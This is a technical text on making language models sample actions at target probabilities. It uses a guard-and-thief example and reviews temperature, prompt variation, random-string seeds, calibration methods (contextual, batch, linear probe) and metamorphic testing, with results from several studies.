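| Ask for a description of the distribution | The prompt, and a program that draws | One call per context, after which draws are free |
| Vary the wording and option order | The prompt, and a program that picks a version | No extra calls |
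| Have the model write a random string first | The prompt | A string and a written calculation in every call |
| Supply a random number | The prompt, and a random number generator | A written calculation in every call |
| Show the model its past choices | The prompt, and a stored record | Longer prompts, and calls that can't run in parallel |

### Temperature

If the guard answers at once with a single token, the effect of temperature follows from the softmax formula. Both doors have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

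log [p(1)/p(2)] = [z(1) − z(2)] / T

The left side is the log-odds of door 1, and temperature divides it. At T = 1 the guard's log-odds are log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, while the target's are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so the right temperature is 1.99/1.10, or about 1.81. The guard's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.91, and T = 1.81 would turn those limits into 0.71 and 0.78. Both are within the tolerance of 0.05, so the correction has a good chance of working.

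Adjusting the temperature works for only one context at a time. If the guard watched door 1 at a rate of 0.95 after a quiet week and 0.60 after a break-in, it would need a temperature of 2.7 in the first case and 0.37 in the second to match the target.

Most instruction-tuned models also start much further from the target than this guard does. If the two doors' logits differed by 14 nats (units of natural logarithm), reaching the target would require a temperature of about 12.7. Jang and colleagues put the required temperature near 17 for a 70/30 target and near 56 for one of their five-way targets. The interface they used allows a maximum temperature of 2. At that setting, a guard with a 14-nat gap would watch door 2 about once in 1,100 nights.

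Temperature also never changes which action is most likely, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. A coin that should be fair but lands heads 88% of the time would land heads 73% of the time at T = 2 and 55% at T = 10, and no finite temperature would bring it to 50%. Temperature would help even less with a guard that preferred door 2, since it could never raise the guard's rate for door 1 above one half.

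With three or more actions, a single temperature T usually can't correct all the ratios at once. If a model gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and the target is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, correcting the ratio of the first two requires T = 5.0, and correcting the ratio of the last two requires T = 2.1.

High temperatures also raise the probability of every irrelevant token. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each 20 nats below the token for door 1. Together they account for about 0.02% of the guard's replies at T = 1 and about 55% at T = 1.81. Constrained decoding, if the provider offers it, would prevent this by allowing only the two door tokens.

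Chandar Research Lab saw validity collapse when it ran 12 models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, on 36 requests for a number from a named distribution. Most models maintained their share of valid replies up to T = 1.5, but the share fell at higher temperatures. At T = 3 no model gave more than 30% valid replies, and at T = 5 almost no replies were valid. Accuracy among the valid replies improved only moderately on the larger models. For Qwen3-14B, the normalised Wasserstein distance fell from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3.

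The lab then chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results and ignored invalid replies, which gave temperature an unrealistic advantage. Ten of the 12 models still had larger errors than the versions the lab had trained to sample, which ran at T = 1. Gu and colleagues varied top-k and nucleus sampling as well as temperature, but the models' digits and normal draws failed a goodness-of-fit test at every setting.

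### Asking for better sampling

Jang and colleagues tried several ways of telling GPT-4o what it was doing wrong when sampling from their five target distributions. They also used two prompts to ask it for the whole distribution instead of one draw.

| Prompt | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's measured error | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
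| Error report worded as if about another assistant | 0.50 |
| Warning about concentrating on one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Written-out sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| *List of 20 answers in one call* | 0.03 |
| *Probabilities stated once, with a program drawing* | 0.03 |

A model that always gave one of the most likely answers would score 0.54, so the eight sampling prompts achieved very little, with isolated exceptions. Silent reasoning brought the fair coin to a TV of 0.11 but left the 70/30 target at 0.30. The warning about concentration improved the 70/30 target to 0.125 but worsened another from 0.60 to 0.78.

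The sampling algorithm has the model generate a random number u between 0 and 1, then choose the option whose share of the interval contains u. For a 70/30 target, the model should choose A if u is below 0.70. GPT-4o followed this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but every u it generated was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A. On other targets, it also misapplied the rule. For example, on a skewed five-way target, its answer did not match the stated u in 80% of calls.

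Wording can matter more when the prompt describes the probabilities incompletely. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a 0 or a 1, 100 times at each of 101 different rates. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average TV was 0.25 when the prompt stated only the probability of 1, and 0.12 when it stated both probabilities, with that of 1 first. A perfect sampler would have averaged 0.03. For DeepSeek-V3, however, stating only the probability of 1 worked best. Longer reasoning slightly improved Llama's rates but sometimes made those of GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 worse.

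### Describing the distribution and drawing from it

The two successful prompts in the table move the random draw out of the model. In one, the model states the probabilities and a program samples from them. This proves little when the prompt already states the target, since the model only has to copy the numbers. The TV of 0.03 is no more than chance would produce in 200 draws from the exact target distribution.

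Survey questions are a better test, because the model has to estimate the distribution itself. For each of 100 Pew survey questions, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o once for the population's distribution of answers. The average total variation distance (TV) from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents. Asking for the distribution was also more accurate than pooling answers on three smaller open models.

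The descriptions were more accurate than the pooled answers even where the model knew little about public opinion. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the descriptions had an average TV of 0.34 and the pooled answers 0.49. Still, a TV of 0.22 is a large error, and a program that samples from a wrong description will reproduce that error. Without a survey of a new population to compare against, nobody can tell how large the error is.

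The other successful prompt asks for 20 answers in one reply. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list, and the usual failure returned when they asked for a single answer. With two answers the error roughly halved on most targets, and with 20 it nearly vanished. The model was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing 20 times. It wrote almost the same list every time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between the order of items in different lists. For a fair coin, the lists tended to alternate heads and tails.

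A guard that used such a list in order would be easy to predict. Shuffling the list helps, but a thief who keeps track of the items used could still work out the last few nights from what remains. It is safer for the program to pick one item at random each night without removing it, which amounts to sampling from a described distribution with probabilities in steps of 0.05. Longer lists have other problems. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values at once, the models often returned the wrong number of them, and some sequences repeated every ten values.

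### Varying the prompt between calls

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, which a description of the population can't supply. For these, Jang and colleagues keep the person's profile fixed and vary how the question is presented from call to call. A program picks one of four option orders, one of three phrasings and one of three positions for the profile, giving 36 versions. On the 100 survey questions, this reduced the average TV from 0.46 to 0.36 (21%, calculated before rounding) with the same number of calls.

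The method can work even if the model has no useful randomness of its own. If the program picks each version x₁ to x₃₆ equally often, the pooled action distribution is

π̄(a) = (1/36) Σ π(a | xⱼ), summing over the 36 versions

Suppose the guard always watches door 1 under 27 versions of its prompt and always watches door 2 under the other nine. Its pooled rate is exactly 0.75, but all the randomness comes from the program that picks the version. A thief who learns which version the guard received knows which door it will watch, so the pooled rate protects the goods only if the version stays secret.

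The method also doesn't ensure a split of 27 to nine. Which versions of the prompt favour each door depends on the model's quirks, which the prompt's author doesn't control. The survey gains could therefore come merely from spreading out the answers, because almost any added variety improves on a model that gives only one answer. Jang and colleagues offer some evidence against this. With varied prompts, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans tracked the real gap more closely (a correlation of 0.68, up from 0.57). For two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution each model gave when describing the population, and ended up closer to it than to a uniform distribution.

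Changes of meaning or order helped most. On a subset of 13 questions, varying the option order alone gave 60% of the improvement and varying the phrasing alone gave 56%, while changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words together gave 13%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

Varying the prompt looks less promising for a guard choosing between two doors. On eight survey questions with two options, varied prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average TV from 0.15 to 0.22 and hardly changed Qwen3-8B's. Misaki and Akiba tested a similar method with 50 paraphrases and shuffled options. It did well when all options were meant to be equally likely and worse when one was meant to dominate. One would expect this if shuffling mainly cancels the model's preferences for certain positions without changing how it handles unequal probabilities.

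### A random string written by the model

Misaki and Akiba's String Seed of Thought method spreads the randomness over many tokens. They prompt the model to write a complex random string and then use all of it to make the choice. *Large Language Models Can Think and Act Probabilistically* presents their earlier version of the method, called Random String Manipulation.

The model can choose its own calculation. A common one adds up the character codes, the standard numbers that computers use for letters and digits, and takes the remainder after division. For a 75/25 target, the guard can divide by 4 and assign remainders 0, 1 and 2 to door 1 and remainder 3 to door 2. A made-up draw would go as follows:

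1. The guard writes the string q7Rk2Z.
2. The character codes are 113, 55, 82, 107, 50 and 90, which add up to 497.
3. Dividing 497 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the guard watches door 1.

If the last character had been X, with code 88, the sum would have been 495 and the remainder 3, so the guard would have gone to door 2. The calculation is deterministic, but its result varies because the software samples each character of the string, and changing any character can change the remainder. The model has to write out the calculation, since otherwise it may produce a result without using the string.

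Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the error when m options should be equally likely, m is a prime number and the characters are independent. In a slightly looser form, with n calls, the measured TV is at most

½ √(m − 1) × Π 2dᵢ + √[ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here dᵢ is the TV between the remainder of the i-th character's code and a uniform choice, and Π multiplies the terms for all characters in the string.

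The first term is the bias that remains from the string. If a coin flip is decided by whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even, and 75% of characters have odd codes, then each dᵢ is 0.25. A one-character string would give a TV of 0.25, but with ten characters the first term is only about 0.0005. The characters can therefore be quite biased, as long as each one is somewhat random. If every character were certain, each 2dᵢ would be 1 and a longer string would not reduce the bias.

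The second term is the same allowance for a limited number of calls as in the earlier bound on TV. Even a perfect string doesn't reduce it, and for a coin it is 0.14 with 100 calls and 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the model does the arithmetic correctly. In 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, the remainders of neighbouring characters were fairly close to independent, with a joint distribution within a TV of 0.02 to 0.06 of independence.

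The main experiment covered five models and five targets, with ten runs of 100 calls for each. The table gives the average TV on two of the targets. One is a 30/70 choice, and the other gives one of nine options a probability of 0.36 and the rest 0.08 each.

| Model | 30/70: plain prompt | 30/70: string | Nine options: plain prompt | Nine options: string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
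| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| *Random number generator* | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning, came close to the generator. GPT-4o improved greatly, but a guard with its error on the 30/70 choice would probably still be outside a tolerance of 0.05. Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. With the string method, its average score stayed near zero, the best a random player can expect. It lost more often when the prompt only told it to randomise.

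One of the 25 combinations got worse. QwQ-32B's average TV on a fair coin rose from 0.050 to 0.066. Chance could explain a change that small, but inspecting 1,000 replies revealed a defect. The string began with 7 in 947 of them. In 50 replies, the model decided from the first character alone. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and they produced 43 tails and two heads, enough to shift the overall rate of tails by about 0.02. A stricter instruction about the calculation might prevent this.

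Longer strings don't always help, because they make the arithmetic harder. On the nine-option target, DeepSeek-R1's TV was 0.45 with eight characters, 0.14 with about 25, and 0.26 with about 140. Small models also had trouble with the string method. Qwen3-1.7B came much closer to the 30/70 target, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence on a fair coin grew about fivefold.

Chandar Research Lab tested the method on 12 models and six families of distributions, including Poisson and Weibull, and found it brittle. The error fell for four models and rose for six. The lab couldn't calculate it for the other two because they gave no valid replies on at least one family. Only 4% of Qwen3-4B's replies and 8% of Qwen3-8B's were valid. Gemma-3-12B became less accurate even though 91% of its replies were valid, with its normalised Wasserstein distance rising from 0.22 to 1.26.

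The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the lab's tasks required a model to turn a string into a draw from a mathematical curve, which takes much harder arithmetic than choosing between two doors. When Misaki and Akiba tried three continuous distributions, their gains were also modest, with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic falling by 15% to 36%. The method looks promising for a capable reasoning model with a short list of actions. A tester would still need to count invalid replies, because several of the lab's models failed mainly by not following the format.

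### Seeds supplied from outside

A program can also put the random number in the prompt, so that the model only has to convert it into an action. If the guard receives 0.61, which is below 0.75, it watches door 1. If it receives 0.82, it watches door 2. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could turn supplied numbers into digits that passed a test for uniformity. Producing draws from a normal distribution took a model with at least 8 billion parameters. The same models fail when they must generate the random number themselves, so the conversion is not their main weakness.

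This is a roundabout solution for the guard, since the program that generated 0.61 could have chosen the door directly. It makes more sense when the model has to work out the probabilities from the situation, as it does when simulating a voter. Each call needs a new number, and anyone who can read that number can predict the choice.

The form of the seed may matter. Misaki and Akiba supplied DeepSeek-R1 with random strings instead of numbers. This helped, but when the target probabilities were unequal, it was less accurate than letting the model write its own string, perhaps because models write strings that are easier for them to process. In open-ended tasks such as naming a character or writing a story, the two methods gave similar results. Out of eight responses, an average of 6.0 were distinct with a supplied string and 6.2 with the model's own string, compared with 4.7 with a plain prompt.

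Xiao and colleagues adapt rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, by having the program supply a candidate action, which the model accepts or rejects. For the guard, the program would propose each door half the time. The guard should accept every proposal of door 1 and one in three proposals of door 2. Out of 600 proposals, it would accept 300 for door 1 and 100 for door 2, which is the 75/25 split. Each accepted choice takes 1.5 model calls on average.

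For Llama-3.1-70B, the average TV over all rates and wordings fell from 0.20 to 0.06. This improvement is surprising because the guard still has to make a random choice, accepting door 2 at a rate of one third. Part of the reason may be that an error in the acceptance rate causes a smaller error in the final rates. If the guard accepts door 2 at a rate of a, it watches door 1 at a rate of 1/(1 + a), so an acceptance rate that is too high by 0.10 lowers the rate for door 1 by only about 0.05.

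### Past choices in the prompt

A model can compensate for its earlier choices when they are in its context, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Gu and colleagues gave it all its previous random digits. The digits were fairly even overall, but each was negatively correlated with the several before it, up to about ten back. Draws from a normal distribution remained inaccurate.

Showing the model only the latest digit was much worse. It mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2, so the correlation changed sign at every step.

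Even mild compensation would help a thief who tracks the guard's choices. Suppose the guard watches door 1 with probability 0.70 after a night at door 1, and with probability 0.90 after a night at door 2. It still watches door 1 on exactly 75% of nights overall. After a night at door 1, the thief tries door 1 and expects 3 × 0.30 = 0.90. After a night at door 2, the thief tries door 2 and again expects 0.90. The thief therefore averages 0.90 instead of 0.75, the same as against a guard that chooses independently but watches door 1 only 70% of the time.

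## Correcting the bias of a prompt template

Another group of methods corrects a model's output probabilities without changing the model or its prompt. Researchers developed them between 2021 and 2024 to improve accuracy in classification, where a model labels a text and a program compares the probabilities of the labels. With a small change to the arithmetic, the same methods can adjust the probabilities toward a target distribution instead.

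### How a template favours some answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They typically prompted it with a few worked examples, such as film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new review to label. They found that the model favoured some labels regardless of the new review's content.

GPT-3 over-predicted labels that were frequent among the examples. In a fact-recall task with four examples, 50.2% of one GPT-3 model's answers repeated an answer from the examples, when only 24.7% should have. GPT-3 also over-predicted labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews Negative. Words that are common in its training data were over-predicted too. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book"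 11 times as often as "artist". Together these biases made accuracy unstable, and reordering four examples could move it from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, the model labelled too many reviews Positive and was right only 67% of the time. Requiring a probability of at least 0.68 for Positive, instead of 0.5, raised its accuracy to 94%. Changing the threshold was enough to correct most of the errors because the model could already tell good reviews from bad ones.

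### Contextual calibration

To find that number without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues ran the template with an empty input, such as "N/A" in place of the review. An unbiased template should then give each label a probability of 50%, but one of theirs gave Positive 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, has four steps:

1. Run the template with an empty input and record the probability p₀(a) of each label a.
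2. Run it with the real input and record p(a).
3. Divide p(a) by p₀(a) for each label.
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

Classification needs nothing more. To get probabilities, we also have to divide each result by their sum:

p′(a) = [p(a)/p₀(a)] / Σ [p(u)/p₀(u)], summing over all labels u

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged p₀ over three kinds of empty input. The largest gain in accuracy was nearly 38 percentage points (22.0% to 59.7%), when the biggest GPT-3 model sorted texts into the 14 topics without any examples. Zhao and colleagues compare the method to zeroing a weighing scale and distinguish it from statistical calibration, and in the metrologists' terms used earlier it is an adjustment.

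Suppose the guard's prompt includes a report on the previous night. The guard watches door 1 with probability 0.88 when the prompt contains the real report, and 0.80 when "N/A" replaces it. Dividing each door's first probability by its second gives 0.88/0.80 = 1.10 for door 1 and 0.12/0.20 = 0.60 for door 2. These add up to 1.70, so we divide each by 1.70 to get corrected probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35.

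The result misses 0.75 because the calculation doesn't use the target. Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased template would give all labels equal probability when the input is empty. That is reasonable for film reviews, but the guard should favour door 1 even when it has no report to read. A perfect guard would choose door 1 with probability 0.75 on both the empty and the real input, and the method would wrongly change that probability to 0.50.

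The correction reduces the guard's TV from 0.13 to 0.10. But the guard now watches door 1 too rarely, which is the more harmful error, and the thief's best average rises from 0.88 to 1.06.

### An offset that aims at the target

In log-odds, contextual calibration subtracts the value for an empty input from the value for the real one. The guard's log-odds for door 1 are ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 with the real report and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 with the empty one. The difference, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65.

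To reach the target instead, we need the offset b that moves the guard's log-odds to those of the target:

b = ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.88/0.12) = ln 3 − ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ −0.89

Adding b to the logit for door 1 multiplies its odds by about 0.41, lowering them from 7.33 to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. This correction doesn't use the empty input.

With more than two actions, each gets its own offset:

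b(a) = ln τ(a) − ln p(a)

Offsets can therefore correct distributions that temperature can't. In the earlier example with three actions, offsets of −0.59, 1.46 and 1.90 turn probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 into the target of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Offsets can also change which action is most likely.

To apply an offset, the user must either read the action probabilities and sample from the corrected ones, or use an interface that can add a number to a token's logit. If the system divides the logits by the temperature T after adding the offset, the offset has to be T times as large.

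The correction also has to come before the model settles on an answer. Suppose the guard reasons first, and by the time it answers, the log-odds are 10 in favour of the door it has chosen. Subtracting 0.89 from the logit for door 1 then changes almost nothing, and the guard still watches door 1 on about 88% of nights.

An offset is only as accurate as the measured rate used to calculate it. The 400 calls in the calibration record put the guard's true rate between about 0.84 and 0.91. An offset of −0.89 turns those limits into about 0.69 and 0.80, so the corrected rate could still miss the target by slightly more than the tolerance of 0.05. Reading the logits directly avoids this uncertainty. It is also the only option if the guard chooses door 1 in every call, because the observed log-odds are then infinite.

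An offset is more useful when it serves many cases than in a single context, where a random number generator could do the same job. Suppose a model simulates two equally large groups of voters, who should agree with a statement 75% of the time overall. The model gives agreement a probability of 0.95 for one group and 0.60 for the other, an average of 0.775. An offset of −0.17 changes these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.56, which average 0.75, while preserving the model's estimate of how the groups differ.

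The guard has to meet its target in every context, so it needs a separate offset for each one. An offset may stop working when the wording changes, so it needs to be retested.

### Estimating the bias from real cases

An empty input can introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model is biased towards "yes". On this task, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

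Zhou and colleagues estimate the bias from real inputs instead. Their method, batch calibration, averages each label's score over a batch of inputs and subtracts that average from the label's score for each input. It needs no labelled data, and about ten inputs are enough. The table gives average accuracy over 13 tasks, with one example of each label in the prompt.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L (larger) |
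|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration treats any average preference for a label as bias. This works if the right labels are about equally common in the batch. If they aren't, the method removes a preference that the model ought to have. Take a made-up batch of 20 reviews, of which 18 are positive, and a template with no bias at all. The average log-odds of Positive are 1.6, so batch calibration subtracts 1.6 from each:

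| Reviews | Log-odds of Positive before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 9 clearly positive | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 mildly positive | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 negative | −2.0 | −3.6 |

Before the correction, the model labelled all 20 reviews correctly. Afterwards it labels the nine mildly positive ones Negative.

The guard has the same problem, because its actions should not be equally common. If it watches door 1 with probability 0.88 in every case, its average log-odds are the log-odds of 0.88, and subtracting that average gives a probability of 0.50. The table compares the corrections.

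| Correction | Rate for door 1 | TV | Thief's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Batch calibration | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Offset of −0.89 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Zhou and colleagues also describe a version with adjustable strength, which subtracts γ times the average. They try values of γ from −5 to 5 and keep the one with the highest accuracy on labelled examples. Tuning γ this way raised average accuracy on PaLM 2-S by one percentage point. A γ of 0.45 would bring the guard to 0.75, but we can only find that value by using the target, and it gives the same offset of −0.89.

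**Linear probe calibration** learns the whole correction from labelled examples. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, put the vector of label probabilities p through

p′ = softmax(Ap + b)

where A is a matrix and b a vector. They train both to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p′ for the correct label. Some tasks needed as few as five extra labelled examples. The method doesn't assume that labels are equally common, but it does assume that the labelled examples resemble the cases that come later.

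Accuracy improved most when the uncorrected model was least accurate. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven tasks. Contextual calibration raised this to 50.5% and linear probe calibration to 64.6%. For Llama-2 13B with eight examples in the prompt, linear probe calibration raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 81.2%. Abbas and colleagues also compared using labelled examples to fit the correction with adding them to the prompt. On film reviews, GPT-2-XL reached 86.2% accuracy when ten examples were used for fitting and 68.9% when they were added to the prompt. However, they tuned the training settings separately for each experiment, so each correction may have needed more data than the labelled examples counted here.

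No door is the correct answer on a given night, so the guard has no such labels. The method can still aim for a 75% share of door 1 if 75% of the training cases are labeled "door 1", because cross-entropy is then lowest when the corrected probability averages 0.75. Ten randomly drawn labels are far too few, because their share of door 1 has a standard error of 0.14. It is better to train on the target probabilities themselves, as the survey correction described earlier did with human answer shares. If the guard's probabilities are the same every night, the correction is again an offset of −0.89.

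### How batch calibration fared in 2025

These methods date from an earlier generation of models, and later work has tested some of their assumptions. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of making models less sensitive to prompt format, including batch calibration but not contextual or linear probe calibration. They tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying details such as capitalization, spacing and the style of option labels. For each task, they measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

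Batch calibration did best at reducing format sensitivity. It significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. Averaging the label probabilities over several templates reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, sometimes because one bad template skewed the average. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy the most but reduced the spread on only one model.

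Seleznyov and colleagues then removed cases until the most common label made up 90% of the cases in each task. They ranked five methods, with 1 as the best rank, by a measure of accuracy that accounts for unequal label frequencies. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest change of any method, while plain prompting's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. So when one label dominates, leaving the probabilities alone can be better than pulling them towards equality.

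All eight models were also more sensitive to format when they wrote out the answer, always taking the most probable next token, than when a program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations of accuracy across formats was 32 percentage points with written answers and 3 with compared probabilities. Correcting label probabilities may therefore help less when an agent writes out its choices.

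Larger models were much less sensitive. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Batch calibration needs logits, which providers of closed models often withhold, so Seleznyov and colleagues asked these models each question in several formats and took the majority answer. Majority voting reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

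A majority vote suits questions with one right answer but would distort the guard's rate. If a perfectly calibrated guard chose five times each night and followed the majority, it would watch door 1 on 90% of nights instead of 75%. Picking one of the five formats at random would leave the rate at 75%.

### Templates with adjustable traits

All these corrections require access to the model's probabilities or logits. A tester who can only send prompts and count choices can instead put numbers in the template and adjust them until the model's choices match the target.

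Manning and Horton used this approach to simulate people who divide money. They started with six published dictator games, in which one player alone chooses between two ways of splitting money with another. In one game, for example, the player can keep 600 and give 400, or keep 300 and give 700. People's choices were fairly balanced in five of the games. With no further instructions, GPT-4o chose the same option almost every time in nearly all six. The average TV between its choices and people's was 0.42.

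Their template describes a player by three traits, each on a scale from 1 to 10: concern for the total payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. They simulated three players, each with its own levels, which gave them nine numbers to choose. For each setting θ of those numbers, they calculated the average distance between human and simulated choices over the set S of training games:

L(θ) = (1/|S|) Σ d(P_s, P̂_{θ,s}), summing over all games s in S

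P_s is the human distribution in game s, and P̂_{θ,s} is the simulated one. The search covered five random settings and then 15 more chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting. In the best setting, one player was almost purely selfish, with 10 for self-interest, 1 for total payoff and 2 for inequality.

They then applied this setting, unchanged, to other games. The table gives the average TV between simulated and human choices.

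| Games | Plain GPT-4o | Fitted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 |

The three-player games were the hardest test. Manning and Horton wrote them for the study and registered the fitted settings before 494 people played. The error fell by about a fifth, compared with half or more in most of the other rows. The remaining error of 0.206 is far above a tolerance such as 0.05. Each game had about 185 human answers, so sampling error in the human rates would account for only about 0.03 of it.

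The method also limits which rates the simulated players can produce. If each of the three always makes the same choice in a given game, their combined rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the closest they can get to 0.75 is 0.67. More players or unequal weights allow finer steps.

### Guarding against overfitting

With enough attempts, a tester can find a prompt that matches almost any set of data, but that prompt may not work in other settings. Manning and Horton give the example of people who offer between $6 and $9 when dividing $20. A prompt that tells the model to pick a number in that range would match their offers but make no sense for dividing $5. Setting aside some of the $20 offers for testing wouldn't expose the problem, because the prompt would match those too. Manning and Horton therefore test each prompt on different games and only consider traits that economic theory links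 to the behaviour.

They demonstrated the danger with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Here they wrote a list of candidate prompts instead of adjusting numbers in a template, and chose the weights that brought the mixture of prompts closest to people's choices. A mixture of ten prompts of the form "always pick 11", "always pick 12" and so on matched the human distribution perfectly. But on two variants of the game, in which people chose differently, that mixture matched their choices less well than plain GPT-4o did.

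Prompts that said how many steps ahead a player thinks did not match the human choices in the original game perfectly, but they also improved the match in the variants. They reduced the KL divergence from the human choices from 2.7 to 0.3 in the original game, and from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the two variants.

A template of irrelevant traits failed even earlier. Manning and Horton repeated the search on the dictator games with a template that described the player's fondness for a television comedy, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. No setting they tried came closer to people's choices than plain GPT-4o did.

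The guard could also pass a test without responding to the values of the goods. A program could tell the model "always watch door 1" on a random 75% of nights and "always watch door 2" on the rest, and the rate would be exactly right. If the goods became equally valuable, the target would change to one half, but this guard would still watch door 1 on 75% of nights. Changing the values and measuring again would show whether a fitted template responds to the situation or only reproduces a fixed rate.

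Searching over many settings also favours lucky results. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts with 100 calls each, and the guard's true rate is 0.70 under every prompt. There is a 96% chance that at least one prompt will show a rate within 0.01 of 0.75. The tester should therefore measure the winning prompt again with new calls and use only those calls in the calibration record.

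## Testing whether calibration survives a changed prompt

The offset of −0.89 brings the guard to its target under one wording of the prompt. Suppose someone shortens that prompt without changing the doors, the goods or the request, and the guard's log-odds for door 1 rise from 1.99 to 2.6. Without a correction, the guard would watch door 1 with probability 0.93. The old offset reduces the log-odds to 1.71, which lowers the probability to 0.85. This is closer to the target, but the TV from the target is still 0.10, twice the tolerance of 0.05.

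The new wording needs an offset of ln 3 − 2.6, or about −1.50. No single offset works for both wordings, because an offset shifts their log-odds equally and leaves them 0.61 apart. The permitted rates, 0.70 to 0.80, span only 0.54 in log-odds, from 0.85 to 1.39. Several wordings can share an offset only if their log-odds lie within 0.54 of each other. The old offset works for any wording under which the uncorrected guard would watch door 1 at a rate between about 0.85 and 0.91.

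### Changes that should and should not move the rate

In software engineering, *metamorphic testing* means altering an input and checking how the output responds. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes it as specifying in advance whether the output should stay the same or change in a predictable way. For the guard, the formula v₁/(v₁ + v₂) gives the right rate after every change.

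| Change to the prompt | Example | Target for door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Pick a door to watch" for "Which door will you guard?" | 0.75 |
| Layout | Values in a table instead of a sentence | 0.75 |
| Option order | Door 2 listed first | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about the weather | 0.75 |
| Longer context | Ten earlier messages about other business | 0.75 |
| Both values scaled | Goods worth 30 and 10 | 0.75 |
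| Larger difference | Goods worth 9 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Equal values | Goods worth 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Values swapped | Goods worth 1 and 3 | 0.25 |

The test should vary the order of the options, because Gu and colleagues found that reordering a list of actions can change which one a model favours. The tester should fill in the last column before querying the model, since some cases are debatable. For example, the guard's declaration sets the same target after a break-in as after a quiet week, even though a report of a break-in might seem to call for a different rate.

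A guard that watches door 1 on a random 75% of nights, whatever the goods are worth, passes the first six rows perfectly. When the values are swapped, its TV is 0.50, and a thief who always goes for door 2 makes 2.25 on average. Testing only the last three rows could miss a guard that responds well to new values under one wording but badly under another.

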